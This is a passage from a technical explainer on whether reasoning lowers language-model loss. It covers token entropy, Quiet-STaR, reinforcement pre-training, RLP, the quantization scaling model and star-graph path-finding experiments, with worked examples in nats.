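Machine-learning software normally uses natural logarithms, so the unit is probably nats. If so, Qwen3-8B was less uncertain at four-fifths of its tokens than someone guessing a fair coin flip. Guan and colleagues report 60 per cent as a share of tokens ranked by entropy, so that figure doesn't depend on the unit.

In a solution of 10,000 tokens, the most uncertain 0.5 per cent would be about 50 tokens, with a combined entropy of at least 78 nats. That is over thirty times the 2.30 nats saved by solving one ten-way question instead of hedging over its answers.

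### Why entropy is not the same as a possible saving

Better reasoning could not remove all of those 78 nats. If a model's prediction is calibrated, the expected saving from becoming certain of the next token equals the prediction's entropy, but at many high-entropy tokens, solving the problem would still leave some uncertainty about which token comes next.

Many of these tokens are connectives. In the sample from Wang and colleagues, the words with the highest average entropy include "wait", "however", "unless", "thus" and "suppose". Word endings, fragments of code and parts of mathematical expressions have the lowest averages. Guan and colleagues also found that the highest-entropy tokens were mainly transition words.

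Suppose a model has detected an error in its working and is equally likely to continue with "However" or "But". The entropy is ln 2, or 0.69 nats, and more reasoning about the mathematics would not reduce it, because only the wording is uncertain. But if a writer uses "however" only after a step that fails, a model can predict the word better by checking the step. Entropy alone therefore doesn't show whether more reasoning would lower the loss.

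A model's prediction can also have low entropy where solving the problem would save a lot of loss. Suppose the book's answer to the remainder exercise is 1, but a model puts probability 0.99 on 3 and splits the rest evenly over the other three digits. The entropy of its prediction is only 0.07 nats, but its loss is 5.70 nats. A model certain of the right answer would save all 5.70 nats.

In worked solutions, the answer often has low entropy because the working has already determined it. Li and colleagues show a solution that adds the integers from 1 to 2000, with a minus sign before every power of two. The high-entropy tokens they highlight include "So", "Then" and "wait", but not the digits of the answer, 1,996,906.

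A more basic problem is that models wrote the text in all three studies. When a model samples from its own probabilities, those probabilities are the true distribution P. The forward KL divergence is then zero, so the expected loss is all entropy, which no predictor can reduce. Qwen3-8B produced each "however" by a random draw, like a throw of the four-sided die. Wang and colleagues sampled at a temperature of 1, which leaves a model's probabilities unchanged, so this applies to their million tokens unless the sampler discarded unlikely tokens.

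Li and colleagues examined solutions written by DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B. If a different model computed the entropies, it could have some removable loss on this text, but its entropy wouldn't measure how much. People also write differently from these models. A published proof seldom contains the word "wait" and often leaves out steps that a reasoning model would write down.

We learn more from these studies about how to train and run reasoning models. Wang and colleagues used reinforcement learning that rewards correct answers, and updated the model only at the 20 per cent of tokens with the highest entropy. With a base model of 8 billion parameters, this worked about as well as updating at every token. With 32 billion parameters, it scored 7.71 points higher than updating at every token on the 2024 AIME and 11.04 points higher on the 2025 AIME. Training on only the other 80 per cent of tokens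 gave much worse results.

But high entropy doesn't reliably indicate good reasoning. Guan and colleagues interpret a burst of high entropy as a sign that a model's reasoning has gone wrong, and use it as a signal to stop the reasoning early. Li and colleagues prefer training solutions with a large entropy sum, calculated over the 0.5 per cent of tokens with the highest entropy. A model trained on the fifth of solutions with the largest sums averaged 31.34 per cent on seven mathematics benchmarks, compared with 23.86 per cent for a random fifth. Yet they also found that incorrect solutions had larger sums on average than correct solutions to the same competition problems.

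### Thinking at every token

To find out how much reasoning lowers the loss, we have to compare predictions of the same text with and without it. Zelikman, Harik and colleagues (2024) made an early attempt in *Quiet-STaR*. They continued training Mistral 7B, an open pretrained model, on web pages, most of them technical, and had it generate a short hidden thought after every token.

At each position, the model predicts the next token both with and without the thought. A small added network, the mixing head, sets the weight given to the prediction made with the thought. The model generates several thoughts at each position. Each thought's reward is the log probability that the mixed prediction gives to the next few true tokens, minus the average of that log probability over all the thoughts at that position. Reinforcement learning then makes the better thoughts more likely. When Zelikman and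 colleagues removed the mixing head and used only the predictions made after thinking, the model quickly learned to ignore its thoughts.

They point out that, in principle, thoughts cannot improve the predictions of a model that is already optimal. Thoughts can only help a limited model use information already in the context, which is the kind of gain V-information measures.

On average, the thoughts did little to improve the prediction of arbitrary tokens. Compared with the model without thoughts, the log probability of most tokens barely changed, but it rose substantially for a small fraction of hard tokens. Zelikman and colleagues describe this distribution in words and show it in a density plot in the appendix, but they don't give an average or percentiles in nats.

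Reasoning can lower the loss a lot on a few tokens but lower the average only slightly. If it saved 1 nat on 2 per cent of tokens and nothing on the rest, the average loss would fall by 0.02 nats per token, which is 1 per cent of an initial loss of 2 nats.

Gains on hard tokens can also be misleading, because they can arise by chance. Suppose two models independently assign probability 0.7 to a random digit in the remainder exercise and 0.1 to each of the other three. Call a token hard if the first model gave the printed digit only 0.1. On hard tokens, the second model's average loss is 1.82 nats and the first's is 2.30, so the second appears to save 0.49 nats. On the remaining tokens it does 1.46 nats worse, and the average difference over all tokens is zero.

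Thoughts that changed the model's predictions at random would produce a similar pattern if hard tokens were defined as those with a high loss without a thought. But they would also raise the loss on easy tokens, whereas Zelikman and colleagues report a distribution skewed towards improvement. Chance is therefore unlikely to explain the whole effect, but the size of the real saving depends on the average change in loss.

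In the examples, the thoughts helped most with tokens that depended on recalling something relevant, such as the name of a theorem or the start of the next step in a proof. In a passage on how to make magnesium nitride, the model began writing out the reaction in its thought, starting with magnesium, which made it easier to predict that the procedure starts by heating the metal. Other useful thoughts resembled a rough draft of the next words. For example, one thought contained the phrase "to be the more difficult" before the text described part of a proof as "trickiest for students".

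Without any training on the benchmarks, accuracy rose from 5.9 to 10.9 per cent on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, and from 36.3 to 47.2 per cent on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test. Training on more general web text instead of the technical pages raised the scores to only 8.1 and 42.6 per cent. This fits the expectation that technical text has more tokens where thinking helps. The accuracies don't measure how many nats the thoughts saved on the web pages, since a model can get better at answering questions while its average loss on other text hardly changes.

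### Concentrating on the hard tokens

If most tokens gain nothing from reasoning, a method can save computing time by skipping them. Dong, Dong and colleagues (2025) did this in their method, reinforcement pre-training. They started from a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model that could already reason, and trained it on 4,428 competition problems with their solutions. They used a 1.5-billion-parameter model to calculate the entropy over its 16 most likely next tokens at each position, and discarded the positions where it was low.

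At each remaining position, the large model writes eight chains of thought, each ending in a prediction of what comes next. A prediction gets a reward of 1 if it exactly matches the start of the true continuation and stops at the end of a token, and 0 otherwise.

Dong and colleagues tested the result on 200 held-out samples, at positions where the original 14-billion-parameter model had an entropy above 0.5, 1.0 or 1.5. They call these positions easy, medium and hard, though even the easy positions are harder to predict than most tokens. The table gives the percentage of next tokens that each method predicted correctly.

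| Positions with entropy above | Original model, no reasoning | Original model, reasoning first | Trained model, reasoning first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 41.60 | 3.31 | 45.11 |
| 1.0 | 29.46 | 1.66 | 33.56 |
| 1.5 | 20.43 | 1.41 | 23.75 |

Reasoning after training beat ordinary prediction by 3.3 to 4.1 percentage points. Reasoning without that training was far worse than not reasoning, even though the original model was good at solving problems. Predicting the exact next token of a document is an unfamiliar task for it. In one printed example, the model's reasoning considers whether the next token might be a backslash from the formatting code. Much of the jump from the middle column to the last must therefore come from learning the task, so the fairer comparison is with ordinary prediction.

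Even the trained model often reasons about the next token without solving a problem. In another example, a text on the length of vectors has reached the words "go over some". The model considers "examples", "steps" and "methods", and how textbooks usually proceed. Such reasoning about the writer's wording and plan can lower the loss on these tokens, but that reduction doesn't come from working out an answer.

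Dong and colleagues measured accuracy, and we can't convert their gains into nats without knowing the probabilities the model assigned. For example, suppose that each hard token has ten candidates. The model's top candidate is right 20.43 per cent of the time, and the model assigns it that probability and divides the rest evenly among the other nine. Its expected loss is 2.255 nats. Accuracy could then rise to 23.75 per cent in several ways.

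| How accuracy rises | Expected loss in nats | Change |
|---|---|---|
| The favourite is right slightly more often everywhere, and the model states 0.2375 | 2.224 | −0.031 |
| The model solves 4.2% of the tokens with certainty and predicts the rest as before | 2.161 | −0.094 |
| The favourite is right slightly more often everywhere, but the model states 0.99 | 5.189 | +2.934 |

The reward doesn't rule out the last row. A model that gets 1 for a correct prediction and 0 otherwise maximises its expected reward by always predicting the token it gives the highest probability, even when that probability is low. Dong and colleagues also tried giving a wrong prediction a partial reward equal to the probability the model had assigned to it. This rewards confidence in a mistake, whereas log loss penalises it. The results were still about as good as with the original reward, so the training evidently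 did not depend much on rewarding well-calibrated probabilities.

On two broad tests of knowledge and reasoning, the trained model scored 39.0 and 71.1 per cent, compared with 36.1 and 68.9 for the original model reasoning in the same way. Dong and colleagues also tried continuing ordinary next-token training on the same mathematical text. The original model scored 51.2 per cent on questions with checkable answers. Ordinary training reduced this to 10.7, while reinforcement pre-training raised it to 56.3. Ordinary training on finished solutions may have made the model less likely to work at length before answering. Training on a text normally improves a model's predictions of it, and the lower score doesn't show that those predictions got worse.

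### Rewarding a thought for the loss it saves

Hatamizadeh, Akter and colleagues (2025), in *RLP*, use a reward much closer to the saving itself. The model writes a thought before a token and then predicts the token. The reward is

log p(next token | context and thought) − log p̄(next token | context)

Here p is the current model, and p̄ is a slowly updated average of its recent versions. Only p uses a thought to make its prediction. If p̄ gives each of the four remainders probability 0.25 and p, after a thought, gives the printed digit 0.99, the reward is 1.376 nats, the same as the saving from solving the exercise.

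Hatamizadeh and colleagues prove that, for any given context and thought, the expected reward over the true distribution of next tokens is

cross-entropy without the thought − cross-entropy with the thought

Both terms contain the same entropy, which cancels, so the expected reward is the fall in forward KL divergence.

If the model starts by giving equal probability to each of the four answers, the reward for a good thought can therefore be as high as ln 4 nats on the remainder exercise, but the average reward for any thought on the four-sided die can't be above zero.

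This reward also penalises guessing, unlike a reward only for being right. In the next table, the model without a thought spreads its probability evenly over the four digits, and a model that commits puts 0.97 on one digit and 0.01 on each of the others. The last column assumes that the model samples its prediction from these probabilities.

| Effect of the thought | Log-probability reward, in nats | Chance of a right prediction |
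|---|---|---|
| The model commits to the right digit | 1.36 | 0.97 |
| The model commits to a wrong digit | −3.22 | 0.01 |
| The model still hedges evenly | 0 | 0.25 |
| The model commits to a digit picked at random, on average | −2.08 | 0.25 |

Committing to a random candidate is as good as hedging under the right-or-wrong reward, but 2.08 nats worse under the log-probability reward. Dong and colleagues object that rewards for helpful thoughts, such as the one in *Quiet-STaR*, tend to lead a model to repeat the target token in its thoughts. A model that has not seen the target can do this only by guessing, and a full log-probability reward heavily penalizes wild guesses. However, Zelikman and colleagues left negative rewards out of *Quiet-STaR*'s reinforcement step because training was more stable without them. They acknowledge that this may introduce some bias, and it likely weakens the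 penalty for a bad guess.

Hatamizadeh and colleagues also show that the average log probability over separate thoughts is never higher than the log of the average probability. The last row of the table is an example. Averaged over the random choice of digit, the model's prediction gives each digit a probability of 0.25, so its loss would be 1.39 nats, while predicting after a single thought gives an average loss of 3.46 nats. A model that thinks once may therefore have a higher loss than the same model averaging its predictions over many thoughts, so reports of how much reasoning lowers the loss should state which method was used.

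Ranard's scores for technical papers have much the same form as this reward, except that they involve two separate models.

### What the reward does in training

The average reward over a sample of fresh human text would directly estimate how much thinking lowers the loss, but the estimate would depend on the baseline. If p has learned something since the versions averaged into p̄, part of the reward comes from that learning and would appear even with an empty thought. To isolate the effect of thinking, we would have to compare the best predictions that equally trained models can make with and without thinking.

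Training can reinforce a thought even when it makes the prediction worse than the baseline, which is the model's prediction without a thought. For each chosen token, the model writes a group of thoughts, and the update for each thought uses its reward minus the average reward of the others. The baseline is the same for the whole group, so it cancels. Suppose two thoughts give the printed digit probabilities of 0.20 and 0.10, while the baseline gives it 0.25. Their rewards are −0.22 and −0.92 nats. Training still makes the first thought more likely because its reward is 0.69 nats higher than the second's, although the model would have done better without either. Successful training therefore doesn't by itself show that the average reward was positive.

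The method also doesn't focus on tokens whose loss could fall a lot. It can score every token in a document, but Hatamizadeh and colleagues picked one at random from each document in their experiments. They settled on 16 thoughts per token, each up to 2,048 tokens long, so the model could write as many as 32,768 tokens to learn from one. If, as *Quiet-STaR* suggests, thinking barely affects the prediction of most tokens, the 16 thoughts for a token would often earn similar rewards.

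The main results are again benchmark scores, and the gains are substantial. Hatamizadeh and colleagues trained a model with 1.7 billion parameters on a billion tokens of papers, textbooks and web pages, and compared it with one given ordinary next-token training on the same text. All the models then went through the same fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The table gives their average percentage scores on mathematics and science benchmarks.

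| Training | Before the shared later stages | After them |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 30.32 | 39.34 |
| Ordinary next-token training | 30.85 | 39.90 |
| Rewarded thoughts | 36.03 | 42.51 |

Generating thoughts takes a lot of computation, so Hatamizadeh and colleagues ran a separate test that gave ordinary training 35 times as much text to equalise the computation. Ordinary training averaged 38.04 per cent, compared with 43.36 for rewarded thoughts. The gains from rewarded thoughts also didn't depend on text written to teach reasoning, since training on web pages alone raised the average from 34.19 to 42.13 per cent.

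For a model with 12 billion parameters, the average rose from 42.81 to 61.32 per cent, though the score on one mathematics competition fell from 70.63 to 57.19. After the shared later stages, the overall lead shrank from 18.5 points to 2.8. The later stages therefore also supply much of the early advantage, which may be the habit of reasoning at length before answering. A model can acquire that habit, and score much higher on questions where it helps, without lowering its average loss per token on web pages by much.

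## Does a small share of the loss mean a weak push to learn the solution?

Naming the culprit at the end of a 130,000-token novel, instead of hedging over ten suspects, lowers a model's average loss by only 0.000018 nats per token. A saving this small doesn't show that training hardly pushes a model to solve the crime, because dividing every loss by 130,000 doesn't change which model has the lowest loss. If the clues determine the culprit, a model that names him and predicts everything else equally well still has a lower loss than one that hedges. A learner with unlimited capacity, text and training time would therefore solve the crime.

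The scale of the loss also matters little during training. Gradient descent changes each parameter in proportion to the slope of the loss, so dividing the loss by a constant makes the steps smaller, and a larger learning rate can offset this. Adam, a widely used optimisation method, makes most of this correction automatically because it divides each parameter's update by the typical size of that parameter's recent gradients.

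Real models have limited capacity and train on limited text with noisy gradients. So learning the solution competes with everything else the model could learn, and the push to learn it can be weaker when the saving is a small share of the loss.

### Competition for capacity and data

Suppose a model has room for one more improvement. It could learn to solve a kind of ten-way problem, which would save 2.3 nats on one token in 100,000, or 0.000023 nats per token on average. Or it could learn to place commas slightly better, which would save 0.001 nats on 5 per cent of tokens, or 0.00005 nats per token on average. Learning to place commas would reduce the average loss by more than twice as much, even though the improvement on any single token would be too small to notice.

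If the two improvements take up equal capacity, the model that learned the commas has the lowest loss. But learning to solve the problem would reduce the loss more per parameter if it needed less than 46 per cent of the capacity that the commas need. Learning a compact solution to a rare problem can therefore be a better use of capacity than learning a common pattern that takes many parameters to capture.

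A decision that occurs once in 100,000 tokens still appears ten million times in a training run of a trillion tokens. But the other tokens add noise. If every decision token pushes a parameter up by one unit, and every other token pushes it up or down by one unit at random, then after n tokens the decision tokens have moved it by n/100,000 and the random pushes have typically moved it by √n. The two are equal after ten billion tokens. After a trillion, the decision tokens have contributed ten million units and the noise about one million. Real gradients are less regular than this, and there is much less noise if few other tokens affect the parameter.

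Description length gives another rough estimate of when a procedure is worth learning. By Finzi and colleagues' criterion, the procedure has to save more bits of loss than it takes to describe it. A correct answer to a ten-way problem saves 3.32 bits, so a procedure that takes a million bits to describe has to get about 301,000 such decisions right to save that much. If it is right only 90 per cent of the time and assigns its answers that probability, it saves an average of 2.54 bits per decision and needs about 394,000 decisions. Later mentions of the same answer don't count as new decisions, because a model that updates correctly loses bits to hedging only the first time the answer appears.

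At one decision per 100,000 tokens, the perfect procedure breaks even after about 30 billion tokens. A million-bit improvement in predicting commas would break even after about 14 billion. Both are small compared with a training run of a trillion tokens.

The break-even point is only a heuristic, because ordinary pretraining doesn't penalize a model for the bits it uses to store a procedure. The developers fix the number of parameters in advance, and an unused parameter takes as much compute to run as a used one. The estimate also ignores the difficulty of finding the procedure, which can be by far the largest obstacle.

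### Learning skills in order of frequency

Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) built a theory of training around this kind of competition in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*. They suppose that prediction depends on many separate skills, called quanta, and that a model has either learned each one or not. In their theory, the model learns the most useful skills first. If every skill reduces the loss by the same amount each time it applies, the model learns them in order of how often they apply.

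They also assume that the frequency of the kth skill is proportional to 1/k^(α+1), for some positive α. After a model has learned the first n skills, the remaining loss comes from the rarer ones, whose total frequency is roughly proportional to 1/n^α. The average loss therefore falls smoothly as models grow, even though they learn each skill abruptly.

With α = 1, for example, a skill that applies to one token in 100,000 would be about the 247th skill learned. Doubling the number of learned skills would roughly halve the remaining loss. In this picture, a skill that accounts for a small share of the loss is learned later, but a large enough model still learns it.

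Michaud and colleagues tested the idea on artificial puzzles. Part of each input identifies the puzzle to solve, and the answer is whether a specific small set of bits contains an odd number of ones. Until a network learns a puzzle, it can only hedge, at a loss of ln 2. The loss on individual puzzles fell sharply, generally earlier for more common puzzles, while the average loss fell smoothly. For real language models, they grouped tokens by the similarity of their gradients and tentatively found that the group sizes roughly followed the predicted power law. The grouping method affects those sizes, so this evidence is weaker than the puzzle results.

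Later work supports parts of the theory and complicates others. *An exactly solvable model for emergence and scaling laws in the multitask sparse parity problem* (Nam, Fonseca and colleagues, 2024) mathematically solves a simplified model of the same puzzles. With a single fitted parameter, the model reproduced the points at which new skills appeared in a two-layer network as training time, data or size increased. *On the creation of narrow AI* (Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark, 2025) studies puzzles that build on one another. It found that a network sometimes needs training on a broad mixture to learn a narrow skill, because the easier puzzles act as a curriculum. Since the broad mixture dilutes the narrow skill's share of the loss, it should have weakened the push to learn that skill.

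### The gradient at a hedge

To see why easier material can help, we need to look at what a hedge contributes to training. A model's last layer gives every possible next token a score, called a logit, and softmax turns the logits into probabilities. The slope of the log loss with respect to a token's logit has a simple formula:

predicted probability − 1, for the token that came next

predicted probability, for every other token

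Training moves each logit in the opposite direction to its slope, so it raises the observed token's logit and lowers the others. The table gives the slopes for an even hedge over the four possible remainders of a power of 7.

| Digit in the book | Slope for 1 | Slope for 2 | Slope for 3 | Slope for 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.75 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.25 | −0.75 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.25 | −0.75 | 0.25 |
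| 4 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | −0.75 |
| Average | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Each exercise pushes the logits hard, whereas a token that the model already predicts with probability 0.99 has a slope of only −0.01. But if the four digits are equally common and the exercises all look alike to the model, the pushes cancel. They also cancel at any uneven hedge that is calibrated, because the average prediction equals the average outcome. A fair four-sided die produces the same table, so a token can have large gradients even when there is nothing to solve.

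The model can improve on the hedge if it has a feature, meaning some internal quantity, that differs between exercises and is related to the answer. Suppose one feature is active only when the exponent is even. The digit is then 1 or 4, each half the time. Averaged over these exercises, the slopes for 1 and 4 are −0.25 and those for 2 and 3 are +0.25. Training therefore strengthens the connections from this feature to 1 and 4, and once the model uses the feature fully, the loss has fallen by ln 2.

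A feature that detects multiples of 3 would be useless here, because all four remainders are equally common among such exponents and the slopes still average to zero. Training can also reshape the features, but when the model is hedging, training pushes consistently toward a small change in a feature only if the effects of that change are related to the answer.

Some answers depend on several facts together, and no single fact helps predict them. Suppose a text gives the results of two fair coin tosses and then says whether they match. Knowing only one toss leaves the probability of a match at one half. A model could therefore have a perfect feature for each toss, and the gradient would still not push it, on average, to use either feature alone. The model needs a feature that combines the tosses at least slightly before the gradient can strengthen that feature.

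### A puzzle with almost no dilution

If dilution were the main obstacle, a model should easily learn a decision that accounts for nearly all of its loss. Bachmann and Nagarajan's graph puzzle tests this. The model has to write the path from a central node to the end of the correct arm.

In each example, the nodes have random numbers as labels. The prompt lists the connections in random order, each as a pair with the node nearer the centre first, and then gives the centre and the goal. In the five-arm version, each path has five nodes, including the centre. Bachmann and Nagarajan trained on 200,000 graphs and tested on new graphs of the same shape. They used a small transformer trained from scratch, the pretrained GPT-2 Large, and Mamba, a recurrent design without attention.

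A person can solve the puzzle by starting at the goal and tracing the arm back to the centre. Under teacher forcing, a model is given the previous true node, so it can predict every node after the first step by looking up the pair that begins with that node. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this shortcut the Clever Hans cheat. To check for it, they gave each model a randomly chosen first step and let it continue. With five arms, both transformers followed the chosen arm to its end every time, and Mamba did so in 99.5 per cent of cases, whether or not the arm led to the goal.

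The shortcut can't supply the first step. A model that hedges over five arms loses ln 5, or 1.61 nats, on that token and almost nothing on the others, which averages to 0.32 nats over the five nodes. Nearly all of this remaining loss comes from the first step, whereas the culprit's name accounted for about nine millionths of the novel's loss.

The models still failed. The table shows the percentage of test graphs that GPT-2 Large solved after four kinds of training. The second row counts only the first step, because that model predicted nothing else.

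| Training | 2 arms, 5 nodes | 2 arms, 20 nodes | 5 arms, 5 nodes | 10 arms, 5 nodes | 20 arms, 5 nodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary teacher forcing | 48.9 | 49.2 | 19.4 | 10.3 | 3.5 |
| First step alone | 50.2 | 50.4 | 18.9 | 10.4 | 4.5 |
| Path written backwards | 99.9 | 99.9 | 99.6 | 99.8 | 99.9 |
| All nodes predicted from the prompt | 99.9 | 0.0 | 99.0 | 97.8 | 0.0 |
| Guessing an arm | 50 | 50 | 20 | 10 | 5 |

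With ordinary training, GPT-2 Large did no better than guessing an arm. With five arms, where guessing scores 20 per cent, the small transformer scored 19.1 per cent and Mamba 20.2. When Bachmann and Nagarajan removed the rest of the path, so that the difficult decision made up the whole loss, the model still scored 18.9 per cent (second row). Dilution alone therefore can't explain the failure.

The models eventually fit their training graphs by memorising them. Their loss on new graphs could then be well above 1.61 nats, because a model that had memorised its answers might guess confidently. For example, if it put a probability of 0.99 on a random arm, its expected loss on the first step would be 4.80 nats.

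Writing the path backwards makes the task easy. The model first copies the goal from the prompt, then finds each earlier node with a single lookup. The prompt and the nodes in the answer are the same as before, so the models could carry out every lookup the task requires.

The other successful method trains the model to predict several tokens ahead. Bachmann and Nagarajan replaced the true path in the model's input with identical dummy tokens but still trained it to output the real nodes. The model had to predict all of them from the prompt, so it could not use the shortcut. On the graph with five arms, GPT-2 Large learned the nodes nearest the goal first and worked back towards the centre. The method failed completely on the longer paths and on the graph with 20 arms. The small transformer learned only the easiest graph this way, and Mamba learned none.

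### All or nothing

Bachmann and Nagarajan explain the failure as a search problem. With five nodes on a path, finding the first step requires three lookups in a row, starting from the goal. If any lookup is wrong, the model ends up at an unrelated node, which gives no information about which arm to choose. If the model could perform ten different operations at each stage, there would be 1,000 possible sequences, and 999 of them would leave the loss at ln 5. With 20 nodes on a path, there would be 10¹⁸ sequences.

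Every incomplete solution therefore does no better than a guess, and the average gradient gives little information about how to reach a complete one. Under ordinary teacher forcing, the model could have learned the intermediate lookups from predicting the later nodes, but once it has learned the shortcut, it predicts those nodes without the lookups. Bachmann and Nagarajan derive the exponential search time under stated assumptions and don't claim to formally prove the whole account.

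Frydenlund (2024), in *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-Star Task for Language Models*, repeated the experiment with smaller models. In the usual decoder-only transformer, each position can see only earlier ones. With shuffled connections, a model of this kind failed in all 11 trials for each number of arms from two to five. It also failed in every trial when it had to predict only the first step.

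Frydenlund then proved that a decoder-only transformer can in principle carry out the whole computation, so the obstacle is learning the solution. Small changes to the prompt also had a large effect. When the question came before the graph and the connections within each arm stayed in order, every trial succeeded with ordinary teacher forcing. With that prompt, the model can use a much simpler method, counting back a fixed number of places from the goal to find the first step.

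With the connections fully shuffled, a model in which every position can use information from every other did much better. A larger version, trained on batches that paired the same graph with different goals, solved the task in at least 91 per cent of trials for each number of arms. The extra pairs reduced memorisation because the answer changed with the goal while the graph stayed the same. This model predicted hidden nodes of the path in varying combinations, so the training targets differed in this comparison, as well as the information available to each position.

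### Making partial solutions pay

A year later, in *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration*, Frydenlund (2025) trained decoder-only models from scratch on up to 100 million graphs, generating new ones throughout so that memorisation couldn't help. Ordinary training still failed, even on graphs with two arms and only nine nodes in total. But several modest changes let models learn the puzzle on small graphs.

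The simplest change was to the question. Frydenlund trained models on questions that named any node on an arm, chosen at random, instead of always the one at the end. Some training questions therefore needed only one lookup or none, so the model could gain from learning a single step. Test questions always named the end node.

The table gives the calculated average loss on the first step, in nats, for five arms with four nodes each beyond the centre. It assumes that the named node is equally likely to be any of the four, and that a model hedges evenly when the question needs more lookups than it can chain.

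| Lookups the model can chain together | End node always named | Random node named |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.61 | 1.21 |
| 1 | 1.61 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 1.61 | 0.40 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 |

In the middle column, the first two lookups save nothing until the model has learned the third, but in the last column each one saves 0.40 nats. This change makes the full three-lookup question learnable, even though that question now makes up only a quarter of the examples instead of all of them.

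The other changes have a similar effect. Hiding or replacing some of the earlier nodes in the path forces the model to make longer lookups, but not always the longest. Training on arms of different lengths mixes easy and hard cases. Training on branching trees also worked when the model was tested on star graphs, because each fork was a smaller version of the same choice. Frydenlund concludes that the model needs training that breaks the task into subtasks, and that preventing the shortcut is unnecessary.

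In one attempted remedy, Frydenlund had models write out the first and last nodes of every arm before answering. The models often identified the right set of first nodes and put them in order, but couldn't match each one with its last node. They learned the full task in only 4 of 80 trials. Matching the nodes requires following a chain of connections but not choosing an arm, which suggests that following the chain is harder to learn than planning.

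None of the methods worked reliably on larger graphs. Success also depended on the setting. Naming a random node worked in only 3 of 20 trials when the model trained on a fixed set of graphs with 100 possible labels and the question came after the graph. Why three consecutive lookups are so hard to learn is still unknown.

### Adding targets to the loss

The extra learning signal can also come from a different training objective. *Predicting the Order of Upcoming Tokens Improves Language Modeling* (Zuhri, Fuadi and Aji, 2026) adds a second output layer that learns to rank tokens by how soon they will appear. This layer's loss rewards the model for recognising nodes further along the path before it can predict their exact positions. After training, the layer is removed and the model generates text in the ordinary way.

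They compared it with ordinary training and with a model trained to predict the exact token at each of the next four positions. The table gives test accuracy in per cent.

| Training objective | 3 arms, length 3 | 3 arms, length 5 | 5 arms, length 3 | 5 arms, length 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next token | 33.8 | 32.5 | 19.5 | 0.1 |
| Next four tokens | 100 | 100 | 100 | 19.5 |
| Next token and order of later ones | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

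A model could get 20 per cent by choosing an arm at random and following it. The model that got 0.1 per cent had evidently failed to learn even the easy part, following an arm, so the largest graph exaggerates the gap. The results with three arms and length 5 are a cleaner comparison, because ordinary training there matched a random choice of arm.

Zuhri and colleagues also trained models of up to 7 billion parameters on web text. On LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, the ranking objective lowered the 7-billion-parameter model's perplexity from 7.97 to 7.64, saving about 0.04 nats per final word. Accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, rose from 24.3 to 30.9 per cent. Accuracy on the MATH benchmark fell from 21.7 to 20.4 per cent after further training on mathematics. The ranking objective can therefore help on ordinary text, but these results don't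 establish that better lookahead caused the gains.

Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025), in *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, use the model's own internal state as an additional training target. A small network predicts the state at the next position from the current state and the next token. They prove that if both this prediction and next-token prediction are perfect, each state must contain everything from the earlier text that matters for predicting the rest. Next-token prediction alone doesn't guarantee this, because a transformer can look back at earlier tokens whenever it needs them. They also report gains in planning and language modelling. However, the proof applies to a model that already makes both predictions perfectly, and training could fail to produce one.

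### When other tokens supply the feature

A model can learn the first step even without partial credit or extra targets. Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues (2026) used one fixed star graph instead of a new graph in every prompt (*Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why*). Their models learned the graph's connections from separate training examples and stored them in their parameters. The prompt then gave only the node at the end of an arm.

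They trained the models to predict the first step for 75 per cent of the arms and tested them on the rest. The models had seen each connection in the test arms, but never those arms as complete paths. Even when training scored only the first step of the path-finding examples, transformers and Mamba models did far better than chance on the test arms, with accuracies of up to 100 per cent. The graphs had up to 50,000 nodes, and finding the first step took up to ten lookups.

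By the search argument, this should have been harder than the original puzzle. Noroozizadeh and colleagues attribute the success to the models' embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent each node. While learning individual connections, the models had given similar embeddings to nodes on the same arm. The last node's embedding was therefore close to the first node's, so the model could choose the first step by comparing embeddings, without tracing the whole arm. When the researchers froze the embeddings so that they couldn't develop this structure, the models failed.

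This is the kind of separating feature that the gradient at a hedge requires. It also appeared when the models trained only on individual connections, so the saving on the first step didn't produce it. The models could have used a simpler solution, storing each connection separately as in a lookup table. In tests on tiny graphs, the lookup table formed within two training steps, while the structured embeddings took about 100. Noroozizadeh and colleagues found that neither a shortage of capacity nor the ease of finding a solution explains why models learn the structured embeddings instead, and they leave the question open for large models.

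Other tokens can therefore build the features that make a rare decision learnable, as well as compete with it for capacity. A decision with a tiny share of the loss may benefit from features learned for far more common tokens. But on the large graphs in the experiment, the models had to learn each connection in both directions, and the results were most stable when the models had extra tokens in which to compute before answering.

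### From star graphs to human text

Bachmann and Nagarajan suspect that the failure extends to writing stories. In one of their examples, a friend turns against the hero, and a later scene reveals that the friend was a double agent following orders. An author has to plan the secret before writing the betrayal. Bachmann and Nagarajan conjecture that a model trained by teacher forcing would learn to predict the revelation from the scenes before it, and would treat the betrayal as an arbitrary event. They haven't tested this. They also didn't try the puzzle on very large models, and they say it is unclear whether the failure occurs in ordinary text generation.

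They also tested a more familiar task, three-digit addition, where a carry from the last digits can change the first. A small transformer needed fewer examples to learn it when it had to predict every digit without seeing the earlier ones, and fewer still when it wrote the answer starting with the last digit. This fits their account, but they couldn't identify the shortcut as precisely as in the graph puzzle.

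In 2024 Frydenlund expected the problem to affect tasks in which a model must reconstruct a graph from shuffled connections, but doubted that it would apply to tasks in general. The 2025 experiments strengthened that doubt, since small changes made the puzzle learnable. Frydenlund also points out that the random labels carry no meaning. In human text, a muddy boot and a gardener are already related outside the story, so a model may have a useful feature before it has worked out the plot.

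Human text also contains many easier versions of hard problems. Exercise books start with small exponents, and some print the intermediate steps. Some mysteries reveal the culprit with a single clue, while others require the reader to combine five. A model can learn to use the single clue first, which lowers its loss even if it can't solve the harder stories. A library of mysteries is therefore more like the puzzle with random nodes than the original puzzle. But if some kind of problem appears only in its hardest form, with no visible steps and no helpful associations, the original puzzle is the better comparison, and a model might keep hedging no matter how often the problem appears.

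## Why can ability change while average loss hardly moves?

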